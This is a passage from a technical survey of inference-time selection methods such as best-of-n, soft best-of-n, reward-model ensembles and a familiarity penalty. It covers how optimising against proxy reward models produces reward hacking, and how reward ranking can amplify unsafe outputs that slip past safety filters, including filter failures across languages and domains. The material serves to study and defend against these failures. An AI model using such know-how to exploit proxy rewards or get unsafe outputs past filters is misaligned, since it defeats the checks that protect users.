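For a given average score percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy is at most about 0.007 nats above the smallest possible value. Ordinary best-of-n is also close to that minimum. By the same formulas, best-of-4 is about 0.02 nats above it and best-of-16 about 0.002. Best-of-Poisson's main practical advantage is that $\mu$ can take any positive value, whereas n must be a whole number. Raising the proxy reward efficiently does not protect the true reward, which rose and then fell under both methods in Khalaf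 and colleagues' experiments.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for choosing n, $t$ or $\mu$. It needs a set of responses for which the developer knows both the proxy reward and the true reward. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Convert the proxy rewards to percentiles, which gives an estimate of the calibration curve $Q(u)$.
2. Treat n as a continuous number and calculate how the average true reward changes as n increases.
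3. Find the n at which the change is zero, and round it to a whole number.

The stopping condition comes from differentiating the average true reward, $\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$, with respect to n:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + n\log u$ is negative below the quantile $e^{-1/n}$, which is 0.94 for n = 16, and positive above it. A larger n therefore helps if the answers above the 94th percentile are better, in this weighted sense, than those below it.

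In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so the best answers lie around the 92nd percentile. The average true reward of best-of-n is then proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}.$$

This peaks at $n = \sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 give exactly the same result. The true reward there is 3.6 times that of a single random answer, compared with 1.7 times at n = 80.

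For soft best-of-n, the algorithm computes the covariance between percentile and true reward within each pool of candidates, weighting each candidate by its probability of being selected. If the average covariance across pools is positive, a lower temperature would raise the true reward. The best temperature is the one at which this average is zero.

The true reward of best-of-n can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that any bounded true reward has at most one, which would make the solution unique. If, in the example with the bad top 1%, the answers in the top 0.01% are all correct, accuracy falls from 67% at n = 5 to 24% at around n = 400, then climbs to 71% by n = 10,000. The stopping condition holds at both the peak and the trough, so a program that solves the equation could return the worst n in that range. The result of Gui and colleagues, that the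 true reward has no more turning points than the calibration curve, allows for more than one. For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues do not guarantee a single turning point, and they report numerical difficulties.

One experiment compared soft best-of-n with best-of-n on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using a proxy that matched the true reward except among the best summaries, which it ranked in reverse order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. The comparison favours soft best-of-n, because a developer with the labels needed to tune the temperature could also have used them to choose a smaller n for best-of-n.

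A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a larger gold reward model supplying the true reward. Under soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature, the true reward reached the same peak as under ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost flat as n grew. With some reward models, any selection by score lowered the true reward, so picking at random worked best. In a few runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and improved only at large n, so a trial with few samples would have missed the improvement. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern "reward grokking".

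The conference version of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also reports benefits on mathematics, reasoning and human preferences. HedgeTune's labels can come from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge. Khalaf and colleagues regard this labelling as a one-time calibration, but it carries over to a new domain only if the calibration curve stays roughly the same.

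### Adapting to the spread of the top scores

*Best-of-Tails* describes a method that adjusts the strength of selection for each prompt. It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each candidate the weight

$$w_i = \left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r_i}{t}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n. At $\alpha = 2$, it rises linearly with the score, as in InferenceTimePessimism. With $t = 0.1$, a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of a score of 0.5 when $\alpha$ is close to 1, 2.9 times at $\alpha = 1.5$, and 1.8 times at $\alpha = 2$.

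The program chooses $\alpha$ from the highest scores in the sample. It sorts the scores from high to low, takes the top $K$ (about $\sqrt n$), and computes

$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

This is the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tails, applied to each score's distance from the maximum possible score of 1. Suppose the five highest scores among 16 candidates are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.80. Then $\hat\kappa$ is 1.80 and, with $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 1.95, so selection is cautious. If the five scores are instead 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.54, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.07 and $\alpha$ is 1.43, so selection is bolder.

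*Best-of-Tails* describes a large $\kappa$ as a "heavy tail", meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. In the method's statistical model, 32% of answers score above 0.99 when $\kappa = 4$, compared with one in 10,000 when $\kappa = 0.5$. This differs from heavy-tailed error, in which rare but enormous scoring errors dominate the highest scores. A verifier that gives many correct answers scores such as 0.99 and 0.999 would have a heavy tail in the paper's sense even if it made no mistakes.

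The theoretical case for caution comes from a bound on the harm from reward-model error. When many scores are near the maximum, this bound grows without limit as the temperature falls if the weights are exponential, but stays below a fixed limit if they are linear. The argument takes the reward model's average error as given and does not show that errors are larger on prompts with many high scores.

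*Best-of-Tails* reports tests on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and AlpacaFarm with up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n tended to over-optimise, while InferenceTimePessimism often levelled off early. The paper's adaptive rule beat all three methods for some combinations of base policy and reward model, and matched the best of them for others.

Part of the advantage may come from a simplification in the printed algorithm, which leaves out the constant that lets InferenceTimePessimism give low scores no weight. Without that constant, at $\alpha = 2$, a score of 1 gets at most twice the weight of a score of 0.5, however low the temperature. If the researchers simplified the pessimistic baseline in the same way, that would help explain why it levelled off early.

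The choice of $\kappa_0$ also means that the method may not become more cautious in a new domain, even if the reward model is much less accurate on every prompt. In the main tests, $\kappa_0$ was the median $\hat\kappa$ across the prompts, so half of the prompts always got an $\alpha$ above 1.5, however reliable the reward model was. *Best-of-Tails* also notes that the tail estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be distorted by scores clustered around several values.

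### Favouring typical answers

Another approach keeps the rule of picking the highest score but adds a penalty for being unlike the other candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a 2024 method by Jinnai and colleagues that limits the Wasserstein distance between the selected answer and the base policy's answers. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. When one of the distributions is a single answer, it reduces to the average distance from that answer to the others, so the rule amounts to maximising

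$$\hat r(y_i) - \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(y_i, y_j),$$

where $d$ measures how different two answers are and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If $d$ is 0 when two solutions reach the same final answer and 1 otherwise, the penalty depends only on the share of candidates that agree, so the rule combines the reward model with a majority vote. This helps when the reward model overrates an isolated mistake, but hurts when the base policy usually makes the same mistake and only a few candidates avoid it.

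The number of comparisons grows with the square of n, from 120 pairs among 16 candidates to 130,816 among 512. *From Curiosity to Caution* therefore describes the method as impractical for large samples.

### Several reward models

If one reward model overrates a bad answer, another may not. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of their five reward models. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

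$$\bar r(y) - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(y)-\bar r(y)\big)^2.$$

In the following invented example, answer A is good, one of five reward models overrates answer B, and all five overrate answer C. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in the paper's best-of-n experiments.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
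| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 1 | −3.7 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B, while both of the cautious rules pick A. All three rules prefer C to either.

At n = 12,500, Coste and colleagues' ensembles raised gold scores by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when the training labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. The benefit remained with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the base policy.

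An ensemble of five needs five times as much computation for scoring, but no more for generating answers. Training takes relatively little computation because all five can start from the same pretrained model. The scores also have to be on a common scale. Bradley–Terry training does not fix a zero point, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. The lowest score would then nearly always come from that model, and the other four would have almost no effect.

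The main weakness of ensembles is shared error. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in the mean of $k$ models is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error by 55%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, the reduction is 8%, and even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by only 11%.

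Disagreement among reward models does not reveal the errors they share. The expected variance among their scores is proportional to $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, so highly correlated models agree closely even where they are all wrong. Taking the lowest score has the same limitation, because the lowest score is still too high when every model overrates an answer. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad answer, all five do so only once in 100,000 cases, but if they share the flaw, all five do so once in ten.

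The five models in Coste and colleagues' experiments differed only in their random seed and learned from the same wrong labels, so they were likely to share errors. Such models may also extrapolate in similar ways when the prompts come from a new domain, which the experiments did not test.

In December 2023, two months after the first version of that paper, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *From Curiosity to Caution* argues for a method that needs only one reward model, citing their result and the extra computation that ensembles require.

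Newer work uses labels to decide how much to trust each model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines language models and reward models in a weighted product. With one language model $\pi$, the probability of an answer is proportional to

$$\pi(y)^a \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\hat r_k(y)\Big).$$

The exponent $a$ and the weights $w_k$ are tuned on a small set of answers whose true quality is known. In tests on visual questions and mathematics, the tuned ensemble kept improving with more samples and outperformed best-of-n with various reward models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* also reports that the correlation between the models' errors is a key factor. Labels can show which model should get more weight, but changing the relative weights does not correct the error if all the reward models overrate the same answers equally.

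### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block estimate how unusual an answer is from the internal features of a single reward model. Their method, caution, has five steps:

1. Generate answers to a set of training questions with the base policy. Nobody needs to label them.
2. Pass each question and answer through the first ten layers of the reward model, and record the resulting features $T(x,y)$.
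3. Train a separate network $P$ to predict those features from the same text.
4. For each new candidate, compute the prediction error $\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$.
5. Return the candidate with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

The network $P$ predicts the features well for text like its training data and usually less well for other text, so a large error is a sign of an unfamiliar answer. The penalty reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward-model score, and this work grows only in proportion to n.

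Yu, Wu and Block used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the penalty only on answers to GSM8K questions, but also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
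|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Plain best-of-n lost nearly 8 points on GSM8K between its peak and n = 512, and more than 15 on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. Combining it with the reward model gave the best result only on GSM8K, the source of the penalty's training questions.

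The reward model's features seem essential. When Yu, Wu and Block trained $P$ to predict the output of a random network instead of these features, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Networks that copied the reward model's architecture predicted its features better than simpler networks did, but led to lower final accuracy. The researchers suggest that these networks also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers too well, which weakened the warning signal.

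Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting where each answer is a list of features with Gaussian values. The reward model weights the familiar features correctly, but also gives weight to unfamiliar ones that have no effect on quality. If both groups contribute equally to the variance of the score, best-of-n achieves 71% of the gain of perfect selection at every n. With a suitable penalty, caution's share approaches 100% as n grows.

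True reward never falls in this setting, even under plain best-of-n, so the theorem does not explain the decline in the experiments. It also assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, which may be false in a new domain.

### Why the penalty alone did better on BIG-Bench Hard

The penalty contains no information about whether an answer is correct, but it can still select better answers than the reward model if the reward model's top choices are bad enough. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the reward model alone fell to 1.7% as n grew, so its highest scores indicated wrong answers. Giving those scores any weight favoured wrong answers, and accuracy at n = 512 was 11.0% with the combined score and 22.1% with the penalty alone.

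The reward model probably had a nominal weight of only about 0.2 in the combined score. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives the penalty's weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main GSM8K results. In a separate comparison of weights, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8. A weight of 1 in that comparison means the penalty alone, which implies that the reward model gets the remaining weight.

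Yu, Wu and Block used a separate set of responses to put the rewards and penalties on a common scale. This may have given the reward model more influence on BIG-Bench Hard than its weight suggests. That would happen if the responses came from GSM8K and the reward model's scores varied more on BIG-Bench Hard than they did there.

Yu, Wu and Block attribute the result to misleading patterns that the reward model had learned, such as giving higher scores to long, elaborate answers. They argue that the penalty avoids these patterns by favouring familiar answers. Answer format could explain part of the difference. The GSM8K prompt specifies a fixed format for the final number, and in their examples the reward model gave higher scores to answers that did not use it. It ranked one correct, properly formatted answer 976th out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to first place. Yu, Wu and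 Block acknowledge that on easier problems the penalty can help simply by filtering out badly formatted answers.

Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting instead of better reasoning. The reward model could also favour long answers, and so select ones that hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Removing unfinished and badly formatted answers before selection would test both explanations, but Yu, Wu and Block do not report doing this.

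The BIG-Bench Hard results are still rare evidence about a new domain, since the researchers did not retrain the penalty. They are less clear evidence about familiarity, because the penalty measures how much an answer resembles Llama's answers to school mathematics problems, which are only a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The penalty also has no effect on which answer is selected when all the answers to a prompt are equally unfamiliar, since it is then the same for each. It could even reject the best answers in a domain where they use specialist notation or an unusual structure.

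### Whether the settings carry over to a new domain

The table sets out what each rule adds to the cost of best-of-n and what it assumes.

| Rule | Additional cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson | Labelled answers for tuning | The labelled answers have the same calibration curve as new ones |
| Best-of-Tails | Scores from many prompts to set $\kappa_0$, and a tuned temperature | Many scores near the maximum call for more caution |
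| Distance from other candidates | Comparisons between all pairs of answers | Good answers resemble typical ones |
| Ensemble with a cautious rule | Several reward models | The models do not overrate the same bad answers |
| Caution | Unlabelled answers and a second network | Unfamiliar answers are more likely to have inflated scores |

Of the experiments described here, only those with caution tested a rule on a kind of task it had not been trained on. Even there, the best weight changed between benchmarks. Giving the reward model some influence worked best on GSM8K, while the penalty worked better alone on the other two. A developer without labels from the new domain would not have known to remove the reward model.

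A selection setting tuned in one domain can do worse than random choice in another. Suppose a developer tunes selection where only the top 1% of scores are unreliable, as in the earlier example, and chooses best-of-5 or soft best-of-n with $t = 0.14$. In a new domain, the top 20% of scores are unreliable, and accuracy within the reliable and unreliable regions is unchanged. A random answer is now correct 45% of the time, compared with 35% for best-of-5 and 31% for soft best-of-n with a very large n.

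## Safety filters combined with reward ranking

Best-of-n sampling returns an answer to every prompt, even when all n candidates are harmful. When this is unacceptable, developers often add a safety filter, a learned classifier that accepts or rejects each output separately.

A safety filter compares each output's score with a fixed threshold, while ranking compares the scores of candidates for the same prompt. If an unfamiliar domain raises all scores equally, as with the language offsets described earlier, harmful outputs can pass the filter even though the ranking doesn't change. A score that filters perfectly can also be useless for ranking. If every safe answer scores 0.9 and every unsafe one 0.1, the score can't distinguish a helpful safe answer from a useless one.

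Many systems therefore use two models. A safety filter removes the candidates it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring of the rest. If the filter wrongly accepts an unsafe output, the reward model may pick it.

### The same filter in two domains

Let $u$ be the share of outputs that are unsafe, $c$ the share of unsafe outputs that the filter catches, and $s$ the share of safe outputs that it passes. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe:

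$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c) + (1-u)\,s}.$$

The following numbers are invented. In a familiar domain, 5% of outputs are unsafe, and the filter blocks 95% of them and passes 98% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 25 unsafe and 9,310 safe ones pass, so 0.27% of accepted outputs are unsafe. In a new domain, 30% of outputs are unsafe, and the filter blocks 70% of them and passes 90% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 900 unsafe and 6,300 safe ones pass, so 12.5% of accepted outputs are unsafe.

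The table separates the two causes.

| Filter | 5% of outputs unsafe | 30% of outputs unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, passes 98% | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| Catches 70%, passes 90% | 1.7% | 12.5% |

Even if the filter were just as accurate in the new domain, the share of unsafe outputs among those it accepts would be eight times as high, because there are more unsafe outputs to miss. To detect this, the developer has to know how often the base policy produces unsafe outputs in the new domain, as well as the filter's accuracy.

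### Filters in new languages and domains

Real filters also vary in accuracy. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe two small open filters that check a response while a language model is writing it. They tested the multilingual filter on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, and the English filter on six English benchmarks. The values in the last column of the table come from applying Bayes' rule to some of their results.

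| Test responses | Unsafe before filtering | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses rejected | Unsafe among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual filter, English | 16.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Multilingual filter, Thai | 16.6% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| Multilingual filter, Hindi | 16.6% | 22.2% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| English filter, XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| English filter, WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

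An accepted response is about five times as likely to be unsafe in Hindi as in English, although the conversations are the same. The difference between the two English benchmarks is just as large. XSTest-Response contains answers to questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, while WildGuardTest includes attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

These results may be optimistic for a truly new domain. The multilingual filter's training data included all 17 languages, and Lenin and colleagues based some of its later training examples on its failures on this benchmark.

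Other filters miss far more. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter from Meta, classified about 92% of one set of multilingual responses correctly. Of the responses it flagged, 96% were unsafe, but it missed 43% of all the unsafe responses in the set. Its accuracy was still high because most of the responses were safe. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which covers several subject domains and has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, also found that filters missed harmful content more often than they raised false alarms.

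A safety filter's accuracy can depend more on the subject of a text than on its language. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models as filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using translations that native speakers had corrected. They measured AUPRC, which summarises how well a filter's scores separate harmful from safe text across all thresholds. For responses on general safety topics, average AUPRC was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Even in English, it was about 21 points lower on content that requires knowledge of local norms and taboos than on general topics. Part of that drop may have other causes, because AUPRC also depends on the share of harmful examples, and the annotators disagreed more about the cultural examples.

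Tasawong and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, did best when they flagged anything with an estimated probability of harm above about 0.1, rather than the usual 0.5. The filters often gave extreme scores to responses that people considered borderline, so a developer could not rely on middle scores to pick out responses for human review.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on public benchmarks and on new examples from finance, medicine and law. The table gives F1 scores for responses. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the filter flags.

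| Filter | Public benchmarks | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.4% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 58.0% | 9.3% |
| WildGuard | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.8% | 84.2% |
| ExpGuard | 78.5% | 92.7% |

Two filters almost stopped working in the specialist domains, while Llama Guard 3 did better there than on the public benchmarks. WildGuard scored only 62.8% in medicine, lower than its average suggests. A filter's performance in a specialist domain is therefore hard to predict from its public benchmark results or from how other filters perform in that domain.

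ExpGuard's high score is weaker evidence that specialist training data help. When Choi and colleagues removed those data and retrained the filter, its F1 on specialist responses fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. The remaining training data came from the same process as the test data, in which one language model wrote the compliant answers and another wrote the refusals. ExpGuard may partly have learned to tell the two models apart. Experts also checked only the finance labels.

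Changing the language model can also break a filter. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied classifiers that read a language model's embeddings, the numbers it uses internally to represent text. Shifting the embeddings by 1% to 2%, to imitate a model update, reduced the classifiers' balanced accuracy to between 50% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Their average confidence stayed between 70% and 75%, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the failure.

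### Filters that react to the prompt

A filter in a best-of-n system has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. Good benchmark results do not guarantee that it can, because harmful prompts and harmful responses often occur together, so a filter can score well by reacting to the prompt alone.

Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their English filter on 332 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, to the same prompt. It flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the safe response in none. They then trained the filter on more pairs of this kind and averaged the old and new versions, which raised the filter's average F1 on the six English benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6%.

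The opposite case, a harmful response to a harmless prompt, is also difficult. Tasawong and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 misclassified more than 99% of such examples, often labelling both the prompt and the response as safe. If a filter gives every response to a prompt the same label, it removes either all the candidates or none, so any choice among them depends entirely on the reward model.

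### Drawing until something passes

The simplest way to use a filter is to keep drawing outputs until it accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that making more attempts cannot reduce the chance that an accepted output is wrong.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a program that draws n answers and returns a random one of those that pass. Suppose the base policy is right with probability $p$, and the filter accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A single draw passes with probability $a = \tau p + f(1-p)$, so the program returns a right answer with probability

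$$\frac{\tau p}{a}\,\big[1-(1-a)^n\big].$$

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches the fraction in front. For a base policy that is right 20% of the time and a filter with $\tau = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, that limit is 83%. A stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt does better without any filter. Stroebl and colleagues reach the same conclusion from coding tasks whose tests miss some errors. They find that the best number of attempts is often below 10 if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

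Task difficulty helps explain why the best number of attempts is so small. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted answer within a few attempts, so further attempts mostly affect hard tasks, where more of the accepted answers are wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual checks of solutions. The share of solutions that wrongly passed the automatic check rose with benchmark difficulty, and drawing more solutions did not remove the problem.

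More draws also make it less likely that the filter will reject everything. Suppose every answer the base policy gives to some prompt is unsafe, and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one. If its errors are independent, at least one of 64 answers gets through 96% of the time. Real errors are less independent, since similar answers tend to get similar scores, so the chance of an unsafe answer getting through probably rises more slowly with the number of draws. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent, so running the filter again on each answer would help less than it seems.

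### How ranking amplifies false acceptances

If a program picks at random from the outputs that a safety filter accepts, unsafe outputs are as common among the returned outputs as among the accepted ones. Ranking the accepted outputs by reward can make unsafe outputs far more common among those returned. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls the presence of unsafe outputs among the accepted ones "contamination" and the increase caused by ranking "amplification".

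For any score $t$, let $S(t)$ be the share of the base policy's outputs that are safe, accepted and scored above $t$, and let $U(t)$ be the same share for unsafe outputs. If no safe accepted candidate scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe accepted candidate does, the unsafe one wins. The probability of returning an unsafe output is therefore at least

$$\big(1-S(t)\big)^n - \big(1-S(t)-U(t)\big)^n.$$

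Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe output. Then $S(t) = 0$ and $U(t) = 0.01$ at the highest safe score, and the bound becomes $1 - 0.99^n$. The program returns an unsafe output with probability 0.63 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 500. If the filter also accepts every safe output, choosing at random from the accepted outputs would return an unsafe one 1% of the time at any n.

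A tiny reward model error can be enough to select an unsafe output. In one of Wachi and colleagues' constructions, the reward model scores an unsafe output only slightly above an equally good safe one, so best-of-n selects the unsafe output whenever it is sampled. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it, the probability of selecting it reaches 95% at n of about 30,000.

Best-of-n can select unsafe outputs even when some safe ones score higher. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of outputs were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe accepted outputs had a lower true reward, but their scores had five times the spread. Best-of-n returned an unsafe output 2.3% of the time at n = 1 and 99.96% at n = 8,192. When both groups had the same spread, the rate fell to zero by n = 32. This is the effect of unequal noise described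 earlier, here among outputs that pass a filter.

### A test with language models

Wachi and colleagues then looked for amplification in a real system. They took 714 prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, accepting those to which it gave at least a 95% probability of being safe, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted ones. Responses counted as unsafe if a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labelled them unsafe.

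On prompts where at least one response passed the filter, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. When Wachi and colleagues replaced the Beaver reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2, the share fell to 6.8%. The table separates the two ways an unsafe response can be returned.

| Why an unsafe response won | n = 1 | n = 256, Beaver | n = 256, Skywork |
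|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response had passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| It outscored every safe response that had passed | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The rise in unsafe selections with Beaver came from its ranking. Beaver gave more of the highest scores to unsafe responses, while Skywork gave more of them to safe ones. The filter can't explain this difference, because both reward models ranked the same responses after the same filtering. A lack of safe responses doesn't explain the rise either, because it became rarer as n grew.

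One possible reason is that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a training method that scores helpfulness and harm with separate models. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be very helpful if harm is not counted. If so, a better helpfulness model would not solve the problem and could make it worse.

Replacing Llama Guard 3 with a small version of ShieldGemma gave a similar but weaker result with Beaver. Unsafe selections rose from 12.1% to 14.8% with the larger search (standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points). These percentages exclude prompts on which every response failed the filter. Such prompts fell from 14.2% to 1.3% of all prompts, so the larger search also led the system to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have blocked.

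The exact percentages depend on the HarmBench classifier, which is itself a learned filter. Choi and colleagues measured its F1 on responses at 84.3% on HarmBench but only 45.7% on WildGuardTest. The experiment also used only adversarial prompts, so the rates would probably be much lower in ordinary use. It did not include a change of domain.

### Limiting the amplification

Wachi and colleagues' remedy is to limit how far ranking can move the returned outputs from a random choice among the accepted ones. Let $\kappa$ be the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe, and let $C$ be the coverage coefficient from the earlier section on average accuracy, now measured against the accepted outputs. They prove that

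$$P(\text{unsafe output returned}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

This limit does not depend on the number of samples, so a method that keeps $C$ fixed cannot keep making unsafe outputs more likely as n grows. The paper's method, cPes, keeps $C$ fixed by applying the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism to the accepted outputs. In the simulation where best-of-8,192 almost always returned an unsafe output, cPes returned one about 2% of the time with a cautious setting and 15% with a much less cautious one.

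Coverage control cannot remove unsafe outputs that the filter has accepted. At $C = 1$, the program chooses at random from the accepted outputs, so it returns an unsafe one with probability $\kappa$, the fraction of accepted outputs that are unsafe. This is 12.5% in the hypothetical new domain above. For $C = 2$, the upper limit on the probability of an unsafe output rises from 11% when $\kappa$ is 1% to 46% when $\kappa$ is 12.5%.

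Limiting the ranking can also discard useful information. With Skywork, which tended to give its highest scores to safe responses, cPes returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking. A developer who does not know whether the reward model tends to score safe or unsafe responses higher in a new domain cannot tell whether cPes will help or harm.

### Robots with an imperfect simulator

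The same problem arises when a program chooses physical actions. The robot failures described earlier come from Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), who studied 60 simulated tasks with safety constraints, such as not touching a person's hand. The robot's policy proposes n short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulates each one and scores it for safety and progress. The robot carries out the best-scoring sequence and then plans again.

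The researchers introduced one of three errors into the verifier's simulator: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. Since they controlled the errors, they could rescore every chosen action with the accurate simulator.

Across all 60 tasks and three errors, a larger search still helped. From n = 1 to n = 75, safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate verifier, safe completion at n = 75 was 49.8% and the violation share was 4.5%. The flawed verifiers therefore kept about half the gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

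Some tasks got worse as n increased, which the average does not show. With position errors, the robot handed over a soda can safely in five of ten runs at n = 5 but only one of ten at n = 75. In a task with a banana and an arm simulated as too weak, violations rose from four runs in ten at n = 5 to eight in ten at n = 50, although the robot completed the task every time. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and ten runs is a small sample. When they added more runs for one group of tasks near people, safe completion still fell from 77% at n = 30 to 64% at n = 75.

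Some violations occurred because the scoring rule allowed progress to outweigh a violation that the verifier had predicted. To exclude these, the researchers also tested a strict rule that first rejects every action with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining action with the most progress. They applied it to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, with errors in the predicted positions. The strict rule chose an unsafe action that the verifier had predicted to be safe in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75.

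That comparison covers different sets of decisions, because at n = 5 the strict rule rejected every candidate in 268 decisions, which the researchers left out of the count, while at n = 75 it always found an action to accept. The 66 additional unsafe choices could therefore all come from decisions in which a smaller search would have chosen nothing. The other two errors give clearer evidence, because the original scoring rule always chose an action. Missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the arm was simulated as too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was simulated as too strong.

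The researchers tried two remedies at n = 75. The first was soft best-of-n, which makes a weighted random choice among the high-scoring actions. The table shows one of the better settings for each error, listing safe completion first, then violations.
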